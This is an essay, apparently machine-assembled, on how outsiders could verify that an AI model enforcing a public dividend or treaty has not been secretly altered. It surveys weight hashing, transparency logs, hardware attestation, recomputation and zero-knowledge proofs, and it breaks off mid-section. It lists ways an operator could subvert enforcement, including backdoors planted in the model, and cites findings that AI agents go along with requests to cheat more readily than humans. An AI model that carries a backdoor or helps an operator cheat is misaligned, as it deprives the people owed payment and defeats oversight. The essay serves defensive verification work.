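# Verifying that an AI system enforcing public obligations has not been secretly modified

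## What the public would have to verify

A government or company that earns very large sums from AI might promise to share them with the public and appoint an AI system to enforce the promise. The system would read the accounts, calculate how much the public should receive, and order the payment. The public could rely on it only if outsiders could confirm that the system now running is identical to the one the government or company originally agreed to.

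The *operator* is the party that owns or runs the system's machines and would save money by escaping the obligation. The *enforcing model* is the AI model that decides whether the operator has met the obligation, or how much it owes. A *verifier* is anyone outside the operator who tries to confirm that the enforcing model is unchanged, such as a citizen, a court, a regulator or a rival state.

### Why the promise loses its force

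A strong party usually keeps its promises to a weak one because it still needs workers, taxpayers, soldiers, trading partners, or a good reputation for future bargains. Advanced AI could meet many of these needs without people.

Within a country, a government's most important dependence is on the people who carry out its orders. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, examines how long a political order could last once someone can build AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They note that many states have fallen because soldiers or security forces launched a coup or allowed one. A regime that gave those jobs to AI systems aligned with its own goals could not fall that way. The paper is about how long institutions last, whether good or bad, and does not discuss dividends. But a resident with a claim on such a regime would also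 lose protection, because the regime would no longer need the people who might have refused to serve a government that broke its word.

Treaties between states to share the gains from AI have the same weakness. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on binding states' AI agents to the text of a treaty, notes that countries behind in AI may doubt the leading country's promises to share, because it could go back on them once its lead had grown large.

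Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives a numerical example. Two powers each control 10 units of resources. One will gain a decisive advantage and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1, and each has an even chance of winning. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them. The gamble is therefore worth as much to each side as a guaranteed √(10,000 × 1) = 100 units. A treaty that splits the total evenly would give each side 5,000, so both should sign. Under these assumptions, both sides prefer the even split unless one side's chance of winning exceeds roughly 92%.

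Once the race is over, the winner can take 10,000 units and gains nothing by handing half of them over. Damage to its reputation and one-off sanctions, which help hold ordinary treaties together, no longer threaten it. The scenario is stylised, and a company that owes money to residents is not racing against them. But in both cases the promisor signs while it is still uncertain or dependent, and the payment falls due when it is neither.

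Ten years of small, punctual payments are weak evidence that the first very large one will be made. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that when stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they intend to do later.

### Handing enforcement to an AI system

In game theory, a commitment device is an arrangement that prevents whoever makes a promise from backing out later. Several writers think AI could make much stronger ones than people have had so far.

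In the most ambitious version, proposed by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, parties who disagree but will accept a compromise could jointly design AI systems that embody it and give those systems the means to enforce it, including military means. They write that this "could provide a solution to commitment problems". Their argument depends on how well digital systems can be preserved. Officials retire, die and have interests of their own, and a written charter doesn't cover cases its drafters never imagined. A stored AI system could keep answering questions about new cases as its founders intended. Copies in many places would survive any local accident, and error correction would keep the stored values exact at modest cost. An institution could also reset a working system to its tested original state, or put a hard question to many copies and take the majority view. They claim only that this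 is feasible, and they concede that nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, which is making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

These safeguards work against accident and gradual drift. *AGI and Lock-in* names the exceptions, worldwide catastrophe and intentional action, and a secret change by the owner of the machines is intentional. Error correction under the owner's control would preserve the altered version as exactly as the original. The paper mentions that governments might have to reorganise to allow "continuous vetting of essential AI systems", which is close to what residents would need, but it does not explain how an outsider would do the vetting.

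*Treaty-Following AI* makes a less demanding proposal, in which a state's AI agents would carry out its instructions loyally except where an instruction would breach a designated treaty. Before acting, an agent would look up the relevant provisions, consider plausible readings of them, estimate the likelihood of a breach, and refuse if that likelihood exceeded an agreed limit. The article suggests that such agents could make a promise to share the benefits of AI nearly irrevocable. It also calls today's agents too brittle and unreliable for direct use, and it treats verification as an open problem. To address the suspicion that a state has biased its agents, it proposes publishing the treaty text and the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every exchange with a model). Publishing these texts is easy, but the other parties must still find out whether the agents in service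 run with them, and whether they still do a year later.

Forethought considers two designs. In one, each side hands authority to AI systems that enforce the terms even against the interests of the side that built them. In the other, the parties build a common enforcer, perhaps with its own armed forces. People have never managed to create such a body run by humans, because one strong enough to be effective would be an extremely valuable target for capture. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer might avoid this problem, since a jointly designed system could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. It is more doubtful about systems that each side builds for itself, because the other side may be unable to tell what they actually do. The same problem arises when an operator runs the enforcing model on its own machines.

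Leskelä defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others a picture of its future behaviour that matches its own. By that definition, an enforcing model that nobody can check adds nothing to the ability to commit, even if it is perfectly faithful. The same holds for delegation in general. A firm's owners can discourage rivals from trying to drive it out of the market by appointing a manager to keep it there regardless of profit, but only if the rivals believe those are the manager's terms.

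Very simple automatic devices are easier to believe, since an outsider can see everything they do. They are also too crude for most contracts of any interest, as Leskelä notes, and a share of profits is a good example. A one-line program can multiply a figure by 0.2. Deciding what counts as profit takes judgement, and the AI models capable of that judgement are large and hard to read from outside. (Leskelä writes about AI systems that bargain with each other and mostly leaves promises to humans aside, but the difficulty is the same whoever the audience is.)

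### An operator that owes $10 billion

Suppose an operator owes 20% of its yearly profit to 10 million residents. If the profit is $50 billion, it owes them $10 billion, or $1,000 each. The enforcing model reads the accounts, calculates the amount owed and signs the payment order.

If the operator hides a tenth of the profit, the order is for $9 billion, each resident receives $900, and the operator keeps an extra $1 billion.

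The operator has far more at stake than any one resident. A resident who suspects an underpayment stands to recover $100, which would not pay for an hour or two of a forensic accountant's time. The operator could spend several hundred million dollars a year on concealment and still come out ahead. A payment of $900 would not look odd, because profits go up and down and residents do not know the true figure. The enforcing model makes only one important decision a year, so a modified version could get that decision wrong and answer every other question exactly as the original did on the day of the promise.

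### Where a secret change could enter

The operator could bring about the $900 payment in several ways, and most of them leave the model itself untouched.

1. The weights. A model is in essence a very large file of numbers, fixed by training, which determine how it turns inputs into outputs. These numbers are its weights. An operator that can write to the file can retrain the model to treat some class of income leniently, or replace it with another model altogether.
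2. The instructions and the software around the model. The same weights give different answers under a different system prompt, and other programs may filter what goes in or edit what comes out.
3. The data. A faithful model that reads accounts showing $45 billion will correctly order $9 billion.
4. The routing of requests. The operator can keep the original model running for anyone who wants to examine it, and send the real accounts to a different one.
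5. The payment channel. The model signs an order for $10 billion, and somewhere between the signature and the residents' bank accounts the order changes or stops.
6. The model before anyone committed to it. Its makers may have given it a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour placed in a model on purpose that appears only under particular conditions. Nothing then changes afterwards, and a check for changes finds none.

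Only the first of these is strictly a modification of the model. *Treaty-Following AI* likewise separates checking that a model's weights match an approved version from checking its training data. The article adds that developers also replace their models openly and often, which a list of secret changes would not cover, so an agreement has to say how the obligation passes from one generation to the next. A residents' dividend meant to last thirty years would go through many such replacements, and each would raise the sixth problem again.

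### The tools and their names

A hash function is a standard mathematical procedure that computes a short fingerprint, called a *digest*, from a file. The digest has the same length, often 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing even one of a model's hundreds of billions of weights changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files share a digest if the hash function is one still considered secure. Comparing digests therefore shows whether two files are the same, but not whether either file is any good.

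From here on, *commitment* has its cryptographic meaning: a published value that ties its author to one particular file, which may itself be public or secret. "Promise" refers to the political undertaking, which ordinary speech and the literature on bargaining also call a commitment. If the operator publishes the digest of the enforcing model on the day it makes its promise, anyone with a copy of the digest can detect a later attempt to present another file as the original.

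A *trusted execution environment* is a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, even from the machine's administrator. This isolation is attractive here because the administrator works for the operator. In *remote attestation*, the chip signs a statement identifying the software loaded on it. A resident's computer could compare that statement with the published commitment.

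Every such chain of checks depends on a *root of trust*, which is a key, chip or organization that is assumed to be trustworthy. It might be a secret key that a manufacturer placed in a processor, or an inspectorate that certifies a building. If that assumption is wrong, any result that depends on the root can look correct and be false. Verification schemes differ a good deal in what they use as the root and in whether the operator could compromise it.

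### Trust in the check, and trust in its setting

An inspector's intact seal on an electricity meter is good evidence that nobody has opened the meter. It is evidence of how much electricity the household used only if all the current passes through the meter, and an intact seal does not rule out a cable that bypasses it.

A verifier may confirm that a file on the operator's machine matches the published digest. Trust in the *mechanism* is the belief that this check worked, which requires a sound hash function, an accurate signed statement from the chip, and comparison software without serious bugs. Trust in the *context* covers whatever else must be true for residents to learn anything about their money from the match. This copy of the model, and no other, must have processed this year's accounts. The accounts must be complete, and the bank must act on the order. The definition of "profit"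 in the original promise must also still cover the places where the operator earns its money. Otherwise, the operator could pass every technical test and owe very little by moving its most lucrative business into an affiliate outside the definition.

Confidence in the mechanism can become very high, because engineers can test it against its specification and several teams can build it independently and compare results. The context is messier, and people judge it by the reliability of auditors and courts and a general sense of how businesses behave. Overall confidence can be no higher than the weaker of the two. A verifier who is 99.99% sure of the digest and 80% sure that the accounts are complete can be at most 80% sure that the residents received the right sum, even after further work on the digest.

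### What the operator controls

Computer security usually protects a system's operator from intruders, but here the operator is the one suspected of secretly modifying the system. We therefore assume that the operator controls the machines, the staff and the network. It can open the hardware, see each request as it arrives and choose which machine answers. It also writes the logs and decides who enters the building.

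In a conventional finance department, a $1 billion fraud needs several people to go along with it, and any of them may refuse or talk. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, loyal AI agents lack the moral scruples that hold some people back, are less likely to blow the whistle, and have no careers or personal assets to protect. The article also cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than humans did. Replacing accountants with an enforcing model therefore removes potential witnesses, and technical verification has to make up for that loss before it provides any more protection than the accountants did.

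*Treaty-Following AI* is more optimistic about detecting hidden facilities. Rivals can look for an undeclared data centre through its load on the power grid, location tracking or ordinary espionage, and the article argues that many states would struggle to conceal one. These methods help against large-scale evasion but much less with the residents' dividend, where cheating would take only a single reading of a single set of accounts and very little hardware.

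The assumption has limits, since verification would otherwise be impossible. Verifiers have their own computers and keep their own copies of whatever the operator published at the start. The operator is also bound by the same mathematics of hash functions as everyone else.

Verification detects a breach but does not by itself compel payment. Forethought lists three requirements for two powers to hold each other to a bargain through the threat of retaliation: each can observe the other's resources and capabilities well enough, no single act of defection can be decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Verification supplies only the first. Residents who learn in January that $1 billion is missing still need a court the operator obeys, a bank it does not control, or something the operator wants from them. The enforcing model in the example can sign an order but cannot seize an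 account. The AI systems that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe could seize one because they would have force of their own, so a secret change to one of those systems would put much more than the dividend at risk.

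## The case for published digests and attested machines

Companies that build confidential computing products hold that existing technology lets outsiders find out which model a server is running. Web browsers rely on public logs to expose forged website certificates, and cloud companies rent out processors with trusted execution environments. An operator that meant to keep its promise could apply the same checks to the enforcing model this year.

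The method has five steps.

1. The operator computes a digest of the weights.
2. It signs the digest and enters it in a *transparency log*, a public record to which anyone can see additions and from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed.
3. The server starts the model's software inside a trusted execution environment.
4. The chip measures that software, which means computing a digest of it, and signs the measurement.
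5. The verifier checks the signature up to the chip manufacturer's root of trust and compares the measurement with the log.

Hashing and logging tie the operator to a file. Attestation is supposed to tie a running machine to the same file.

### From the weights to a public record

Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models for customers in trusted execution environments, explains its system with the example of a large model whose weights fill 140 gigabytes. Hashing the whole file would work, but checking even a small piece later would require hashing all 140 gigabytes again. Engineers therefore use a *Merkle tree*. They cut the file into blocks of 4 kilobytes, compute a 32-byte digest of each block, pack those digests into new blocks, hash the new blocks, and continue until they reach a single root digest. With 128 digests to a block, the file's 34 million or so blocks shrink to one root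 in four rounds. The root serves as the digest of the whole file, and a computer can check any block against it by computing only a few hashes.

The operator then signs the root digest with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it, and the operator cannot later deny having done so. But the signature doesn't show whether the operator has signed other digests. The operator could give one signed digest to residents and a different one to auditors, and both signatures would be valid.

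The web had a similar problem. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a break-in at DigiNotar, a company that vouched for the identity of websites, led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that hold every website certificate such companies issue. Website owners check the logs for certificates they never requested. They can then hold the issuer of a bad certificate responsible, though the logs do not prevent it from being issued. Sigstore does much the same for open-source software, and Meiklejohn and colleagues have built a tool that extends it to AI models. Someone who downloads a given version of a model can then be sure of getting the same copy as everyone else, instead of one prepared for them alone.

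Few publishers sign their models so far. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, has long offered a signing scheme in which publishers look after their own keys, but fewer than 2% of its models use it. Sigstore removes the need to look after keys. The publisher generates a temporary key, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties the key to an account the publisher has shown it controls. Low take-up matters for the library as a whole but hardly at all for the dividend, because the dividend involves only one model and the promise can require a signature.

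A log is hard to alter secretly because it too stores its entries in a Merkle tree. Anyone who saved last month's root can ask for a short proof that this month's tree still contains all of last month's entries, and the proof fails if somebody has removed or changed one. The keeper of the log could still show different trees to different people. To detect this, residents' groups, newspapers and rival states would have to compare the roots they received, which is easy because a root is only 32 bytes long.

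### Announced and secret versions

The log also helps the residents tell an open replacement of the enforcing model from a secret substitution.

Suppose the operator logs version 2 in March with an explanation. The residents can see the entry the same day and have until January to question it, have experts test the new model, or go to court. Now suppose the operator quietly retrains the model in December to treat some income leniently. If the operator doesn't log the retrained model, the measurement from its machine will match no entry, and the January check will fail. If the operator does log it, the residents will see an unannounced version dated a few weeks before the payment.

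The log cannot show whether a new version is better or worse than the old one. An operator could log the lenient model openly and call it routine maintenance, and residents who have seen many harmless updates are unlikely to study the next one. So the promise would have to specify who may approve a new entry and how long the entry must be in the log before the model can be used.

### What publishing the weights adds

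An operator can publish a model's digest and keep the weights secret. With Tinfoil's system, a customer's users can confirm that they get the same model every time without seeing it, and the model's owner can encrypt the weights so that only an attested machine receives the decryption key.

A digest alone would show the residents that the model making decisions in January is the same file as the model on the day of the promise. If a court later orders the operator to hand over the enforcing model, the digest will expose an attempt to substitute one that looks fairer. But if the model favoured the operator from the start, the digest would only confirm that the same biased model was still in use.

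If the operator publishes the weights, other people can compute the root digest themselves. They can also run the model on their own machines and test it on thousands of invented accounts to see which kinds of income it overlooks. If they keep copies, the original survives even if the operator loses it.

The operator may object that the weights are a valuable trade secret, but it could use a smaller model for the dividend and keep its best one private. It may also object that publishing the weights would help dishonest people design accounts that fool the model. This objection is weaker here, because the operator has the strongest motive to fool the model and already has the weights.

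Meiklejohn and colleagues propose an intermediate option in which developers commit to their training data with a Merkle tree or similar structure, so that they can later prove whether a particular document was included. The residents might want such a proof for the operator's internal memos on how to minimise its profits.

### From the record to the running machine

So far the operator has only tied itself to a file. The residents also need evidence about a machine they will never see.

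*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) explains how a trusted execution environment provides evidence of which software a machine is running. C8s is a system for running whole clusters of machines this way, and Asad, McClurg and Andrade work for its vendor, Confidential.ai. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the rest of the machine, including the administrators' management software, never holds. Before the protected operating system starts, a secure part of the processor computes a digest of the firmware, the operating system and the programs that system is about to run. It signs the digest with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and no software on the machine can forge the signature.

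Large models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which need the same protection. Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips have a confidential mode in which the GPU isolates its memory, signs a statement about its configuration, and encrypts its traffic with the main processor.

A verifier first sends a fresh random number, which the machine must include in its signed report. Otherwise the operator could replay an old valid report. The verifier then follows the certificates from the signature up to the manufacturer's public key and looks for the report's measurement in the log. If the operator has published the source code in a form that always compiles to the same result, programmers can confirm that the logged measurement matches the code they have read.

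Asad and colleagues include a table of who has to be trusted. They treat everyone with privileged access to the software as untrusted, along with the cloud company's management software, the network and the storage. The chip manufacturers have to be trusted, and so does whoever has physical possession of the machine, which is a drawback.

### Why the software's measurement leaves out the weights

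The chip measures what the machine loads when it starts. The machine loads the weights from a disk after the chip has finished measuring, so an operator could start the approved software, obtain a valid attestation, and then have that software load a different model.

Modelwrap, which Tinfoil introduced in February 2026, closes this gap by including a digest of the weights in what the chip measures. Tinfoil describes the process as follows. Modelwrap downloads a specified version of a model, packs the files into a read-only disk image in a fixed layout, builds a Merkle tree over the image and prints the root digest. Anyone who does the same with a public model gets the same digest. The company then passes the digest to the server's operating system as a start-up setting. The chip measures the start-up settings along with everything else, so the digest becomes part of the signed measurement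 before the machine reads any weights.

The operating system enforces the match through dm-verity, a Linux component that intercepts every read from the disk, hashes the block, and follows the hash tree up to the root. If the block does not match, the program that requested it gets an error instead of the data. Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013. The program that runs the model needs no changes and cannot skip the check.

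Tinfoil considered verifying a signature on the weights before loading them, but rejected this because a malicious host could alter the disk between the check and the load. Modelwrap removes that interval by checking the weights on each read.

The overhead is small. The tree adds about 0.8% to the size of the disk image, because each 4,096-byte block needs a 32-byte digest, or 1/128 of its size, and the digests of those digests bring the total to 1/127. Building the image took 5 seconds for a model of 549 megabytes and 13 minutes 25 seconds for one of 554 gigabytes. Loading a model from a fast drive took about 80% longer with the check, but a server usually loads the model only once, when it starts. After that, the weights stay in the GPU's memory and the model runs at full speed.

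These are a vendor's measurements of its own product, although Tinfoil has published the code. The guarantee also depends on the approved software not changing the weights once they are in memory. If that software includes a feature for adjusting a model after loading, the software's measurement will still match the log, because the feature was there when the software was approved. Someone outside the operator therefore has to read the code before it goes into the log.

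### Attesting one ruling

Modelwrap identifies the model that a server can load, but residents care more about one output of that model, this year's payment order. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends attestation from machines to individual operations on large models, such as training, testing or answering a question.

For each operation they define a property, which is a statement relating inputs to outputs, and a list of digests that the protected machine must sign. For a single answer, the property is

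r = M(T(q))

where q is the question, T the tokenizer (the component that turns text into numbers for the model), M the model and r the answer. The machine computes digests of all four inside the trusted execution environment, where the operator's administrators cannot interfere. It combines them with the name of the operation and the verifier's random number, and the processor signs the result. Evidence from the GPU goes in as well. If q is the operator's accounts and r is the payment order, the signed record ties a particular order to particular accounts and a particular model.

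The same approach could help when an operator replaces a model. PAL\*M can attest that one model came from another by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on a dataset with a given digest. When the operator announces version 2, it could prove that it made version 2 by fine-tuning version 1 on those examples, and a court could then order the operator to produce the examples.

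Datasets are hard to hash for this purpose because training programs read records in random order from a disk that the operator controls, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. Chantasantitam and colleagues hash each record to a number and multiply the numbers together modulo a large prime, which gives the same product in any order. They attach each record's position to it before hashing, so an operator who swaps records on the disk changes the product and can be detected.

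The PAL\*M prototype used an Intel server processor and one Nvidia H100. With Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), a single-prompt task took 43 seconds, compared with 15 on the same confidential machine without PAL\*M's measurements, mostly because the machine had to hash the whole model first. In a session of 50 prompts, the machine hashed the model only once, and the time rose from 227 to 256 seconds. Fine-tuning the same model took 262 minutes instead of 258. An extra half minute is negligible for a ruling that happens once a year. At the same speed, hashing even a 554-gigabyte model would take only about 17 minutes.

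A check with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways to break a security protocol, also confirmed that an adversary who controlled the host's software could not pass off a forged, altered or replayed report. That result assumes that the Intel and Nvidia hardware works as described, and it excludes physical attacks. The prototype handles much smaller models than an operator with $50 billion in profit would use. It assumes that the model fits in one GPU's memory, and the paper leaves training across many machines for later work. The only model trained from scratch was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Proof that version 2 descends from version 1 is therefore realistic for modest fine-tuning, but nobody has shown it for a new frontier model.

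### A public log in daily use

Apple has run a service on these principles since 2024. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Apple wants to assure users that not even its own staff can read their requests, a different aim from the residents', but the residents need the same mechanism.

Apple records the measurements of all software that runs on these servers in an append-only public log. Before a phone sends a request, it obtains attestations from a group of servers and encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match a logged release can read it. If Apple secretly installed different software on its servers, they could not decrypt new requests. This works without users checking the log. Outside researchers examine the software behind each entry, and Apple pays for important findings. Apple's *Security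 research on Private Cloud Compute* lists the company's tools for checking that the log is consistent, downloading the programs for each release, and starting a release on a Mac.

This arrangement could also work for the dividend, with a bank in place of the phone. The bank would refuse any payment order without a valid attestation from a logged version of the enforcing model. 10 million residents would then not have to check for themselves, provided the operator did not control the bank.

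Two details would have to change. First, the residents would need the software to be published before it is used. Apple undertakes to publish the software for a new entry within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant software updates become available if that is sooner. That is reasonable for a service that handles requests continuously and whose users would eventually notice a pattern of abuse. But an enforcing model that makes one important decision a year could be logged on January 1 and rule that month, and the public might not see the software until the end of March. Second, the undertaking would have to cover the model's weights, which matter at least as much for the dividend as the programs around them. Apple's undertaking covers the operating system, applications and other executable programs, which researchers test with demonstration models.

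In the original design, Apple makes the chips, writes the software, runs the data centres and publishes the log. A third party observes part of the process by which Apple checks new servers, but the root of trust is still Apple's own hardware. Few people would be reassured if an operator that owed $10 billion attested its own honesty with chips it made itself. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, announced a version that spreads these roles more widely. New workloads will run in Google's data centres in collaboration with Nvidia, and Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), writing for Google, name Intel as a further partner. InfoQ (2026) reported that the new service would be in preview through the summer while Apple's own servers continued in parallel. It also reported that DigiCert, a certificate company, was providing attestation for Google's confidential computing independently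 of Google's own checks. With several companies involved, a false report would generally require one of them to risk its reputation for another's benefit.

### What the protection costs

An operator could once have argued that encrypting everything a model does would make it too slow. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested this on a server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 chips. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, with the same disks and model files, once with confidential mode on and once with it off.

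With well-configured software, the confidential mode reduced the output of MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, by about 1.5% on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10–13% slower. Standard software not adapted to the confidential mode lost between 30% and 40%.

Asad and Grunseid traced the losses to communication, since calculations inside the GPU ran at practically full speed. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction the main processor sends to the GPU. In one test, a model needed about 185 such instructions for every step of text it produced, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on top of the 4.51 that a step had taken before. Bundling the instructions together removes most of this delay. Encryption also slows traffic between GPUs by 10–18%, and software can do less about that.

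Reading a prompt requires more of this traffic than writing an answer does, so the loss is proportionally larger when answers are short. On eight GPUs, it was 14% when the model wrote 256 tokens (pieces of words) and about 1% when it wrote 2,048. An enforcing model that reads many accounts and writes a short payment order may well be at the high end of this range. For a single ruling, the loss hardly matters, and even the 40% loss with unadapted software would be acceptable.

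Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low overhead figures. They report that Nvidia found similar overhead, but Nvidia sells the chips. They assumed the confidential mode was secure and did not measure how long attestation or start-up took. Chantasantitam and colleagues timed attestation on their H100 machine and found that it usually took about a second.

### What a valid attestation asserts

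Suppose the operator has adopted all of this. Outside programmers have read the approved software, and the log contains its measurement and the root digest of the enforcing model's weights. In January the residents' auditors publish a random number. The operator runs the model on its accounts and returns a signed report with the payment order, and every check succeeds.

If the manufacturers' keys are safe and the hardware behaves as specified, the report asserts the following:

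- A genuine processor, connected to a genuine GPU in confidential mode, produced the report after the auditors published their number.
- That processor started the software whose measurement is in the log.
- The software could load only weights that match the logged root digest.
- With those weights, the software turned an input with digest A into an output with digest B.

The auditors can hash the accounts they were given and the order that reached the bank, and check whether the hashes are A and B. A report for accounts showing $50 billion and an order for $10 billion would pass, as would one for accounts showing $45 billion and an order for $9 billion.

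## The case for checking each decision by recomputation or proof

Attestation requires the residents to trust the chips' manufacturers and whoever physically holds the chips, which here is the operator. Many cryptographers would rather have evidence about the calculation itself. If the residents can recompute the ruling or check a mathematical proof of it, they don't need to know anything about the machine that produced it.

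*NanoZK* (2026), a paper on one such proof system, distinguishes two kinds of cheating that the evidence has to rule out. In *model substitution*, the operator uses a model other than the one it declared. In *computation forgery*, the answer does not match what the declared model would compute. For example, an order for $9 billion could come from a lenient model that the operator substituted, or someone in the finance department could have typed in the figure.

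### Running the model again

If the operator has published the weights, the residents' auditors can run their own copy of the model on the same accounts and instructions and check whether it produces the same payment order. They also need the operator's random seed, because a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random. The computer generates those picks from the seed, so the auditors' copy should make the same picks if it uses the same seed.

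If the promise defines the dividend as whatever the published model computes from the accounts, the auditors can find the amount owed by rerunning the model. An order for any other amount is wrong, so the residents don't have to show which model or employee produced it.

The operator may reply that its own run was the correct one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to settle such a dispute if at least one of the two parties is honest. Each party commits to a record of its intermediate results, and they compare the records at the midpoint. If the records agree there, the first disagreement lies in the second half; otherwise it lies in the first half. They keep halving the disputed stretch until a single step is left, which a judge can recompute without a data centre. A record of a billion steps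 takes about 30 rounds, since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion.

This procedure works only if two honest runs agree at every step, and on ordinary hardware they may not.

### Why honest runs can differ

Computers usually store a model's numbers in *floating-point* format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds their sum to 100, it rounds 100.8 to 101.

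A GPU splits a long sum among many arithmetic units and combines the partial sums in an order that can depend on the chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. The order can affect the result because of rounding, which in bfloat16, a common format for large models, can change a stored number by as much as one part in 256. The difference usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one is chosen, and the outputs of two runs then differ from that token on.

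A single software setting can determine whether honest calculations stay within the expected rounding error. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, set limits on that error and then ran a small model on PyTorch, a standard software library, in its default configuration. In two types of calculation, 2,268 of 3,024 results fell outside the limits, some by a factor of 31. With one setting changed, all 249,384 blocks of calculation that Song checked were within the limits.

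This lets a dishonest operator blame rounding if the auditors' run produces $10 billion and the operator's produces $9 billion. The parties could prevent this by agreeing on software that fixes the order of every addition. Song reports that Verde, a system for settling disputes between parties that have run the same model, includes such software, and that it slows a single GPU by 58–98%. That is again no obstacle for a yearly ruling. Alternatively, the parties could convert the weights to whole numbers, which computers add exactly in any order, and name the converted version as the enforcing model from the start.

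### Fingerprints that tolerate rounding

An auditor can also allow for small differences and look for large ones. *TOPLOC* (2025) does this with a fingerprint of intermediate values. As a model processes each token, it computes an internal state, a long list of numbers. The operator's software selects the largest numbers in the final internal state and packs them into a polynomial, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A ruling of 10,000 tokens would have a fingerprint of about 80 kilobytes. The auditor runs the published model over the finished text and compares the values, accepting differences of the size that rounding produces.

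In *TOPLOC*'s tests, the fingerprints exposed every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, with no false alarms. The check is also much faster than the original run, because the operator's model had to write one token at a time, while the auditor already has the whole text and can process it all at once. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on computers that the organisers did not control. Audits with TOPLOC ran up to 100 times faster than the work they checked. The organisers audited batches at random, paid for valid ones and penalised invalid ones.

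*INTELLECT-2*'s validators also checked how each contributor had picked its tokens. The dividend's auditors need to do the same. A fingerprint of internal values shows that the published model processed a text, but not that the model would have chosen every digit in it, and altering a single digit can be worth $1 billion.

Recomputing a decision requires the auditors to have the weights, the full text and the seed. Song points out that customers of a closed commercial model have none of these. An operator that has published its weights could give the text and the seed to auditors bound to secrecy. If it refuses to publish the weights, the residents need a proof instead.

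### Proofs about weights that stay private

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing anything else about its hidden inputs. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built a general tool for such proofs and tried it on small models, including one similar to GPT-2. Their procedure would apply to the dividend as follows.

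1. Commit. The operator translates the model into a fixed list of elementary arithmetic operations, called a circuit, and publishes a digest of the weights.
2. Compute. It runs the model on the accounts in the ordinary way and keeps the input and output.
3. Prove. Its computers use the circuit, the weights and the accounts to produce a proof, which is a file.
4. Verify. Anyone with the digest, the accounts and the payment order can check the proof without seeing the weights.

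The proof can be much shorter than the calculation because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. The operator turns the calculation into a claim that two polynomials are identical, which is false if any step was wrong. It commits to these polynomials before someone (or a hash function) picks a random point at which to compare them. Song's system has about 2¹⁹² points to pick from, so a false claim about polynomials of degree one billion (roughly 2³⁰) would pass one comparison with a probability of at most 2³⁰/2¹⁹² = 2⁻¹⁶². Real systems chain together many such comparisons.

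A proof takes little computation to check but a lot to produce, because every elementary operation in the circuit requires cryptographic work. Anchuri and colleagues put the usual overhead of proving at a factor of 1,000 or more.

### From 13 billion parameters to 400 billion

An early system called ZKML took about an hour on 128 processors to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which produced each proof in under 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion parameters. Song reports a time of 803 seconds for the largest model on one Nvidia A100.

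By 2026, the largest model was about thirty times bigger. *Sable* (2026) reports that FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, proves answers from Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. According to Song, a FlashProve proof takes 71–93 times as much GPU time as an efficient server needs to read the same text. FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Anthropic's researchers published it as a technical report without peer review.

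*Sable*'s own system works on models of about 30 billion parameters and proves that an answer is correct to the last bit. Its proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little of the weights, and an observer could recover them after about 20,000 proofs. *Sable* therefore recommends the system only for models with public weights, where it lets people without GPUs check an answer without rerunning the model. A busy chat service could issue 20,000 proofs in an afternoon, while an operator issuing one ruling a year would take 20,000 years to issue that many. That operator might still object to revealing any of the weights.

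Song criticizes full proofs mainly because they cover a whole-number version of the model, while the company's servers run the floating-point version. The two versions can produce different outputs on long texts, so an honest company might be unable to prove the answer it gave. This is a serious defect for a company that wants to prove its existing service, but it matters much less for the dividend, because the parties can make the whole-number version the enforcing model and run only that.

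Proofs used to enforce a thirty-year promise may have to withstand quantum computers. *NanoZK*'s security depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. An operator with such a machine could pass off a different model as the one it had originally committed to. *FlashProve* relies instead on hash functions, which are not open to that attack.

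### Checking one path through the network

Full proofs are too slow for services that answer millions of questions, so several groups have looked for faster methods. Anchuri and colleagues cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds by checking only a small random part of the calculation.

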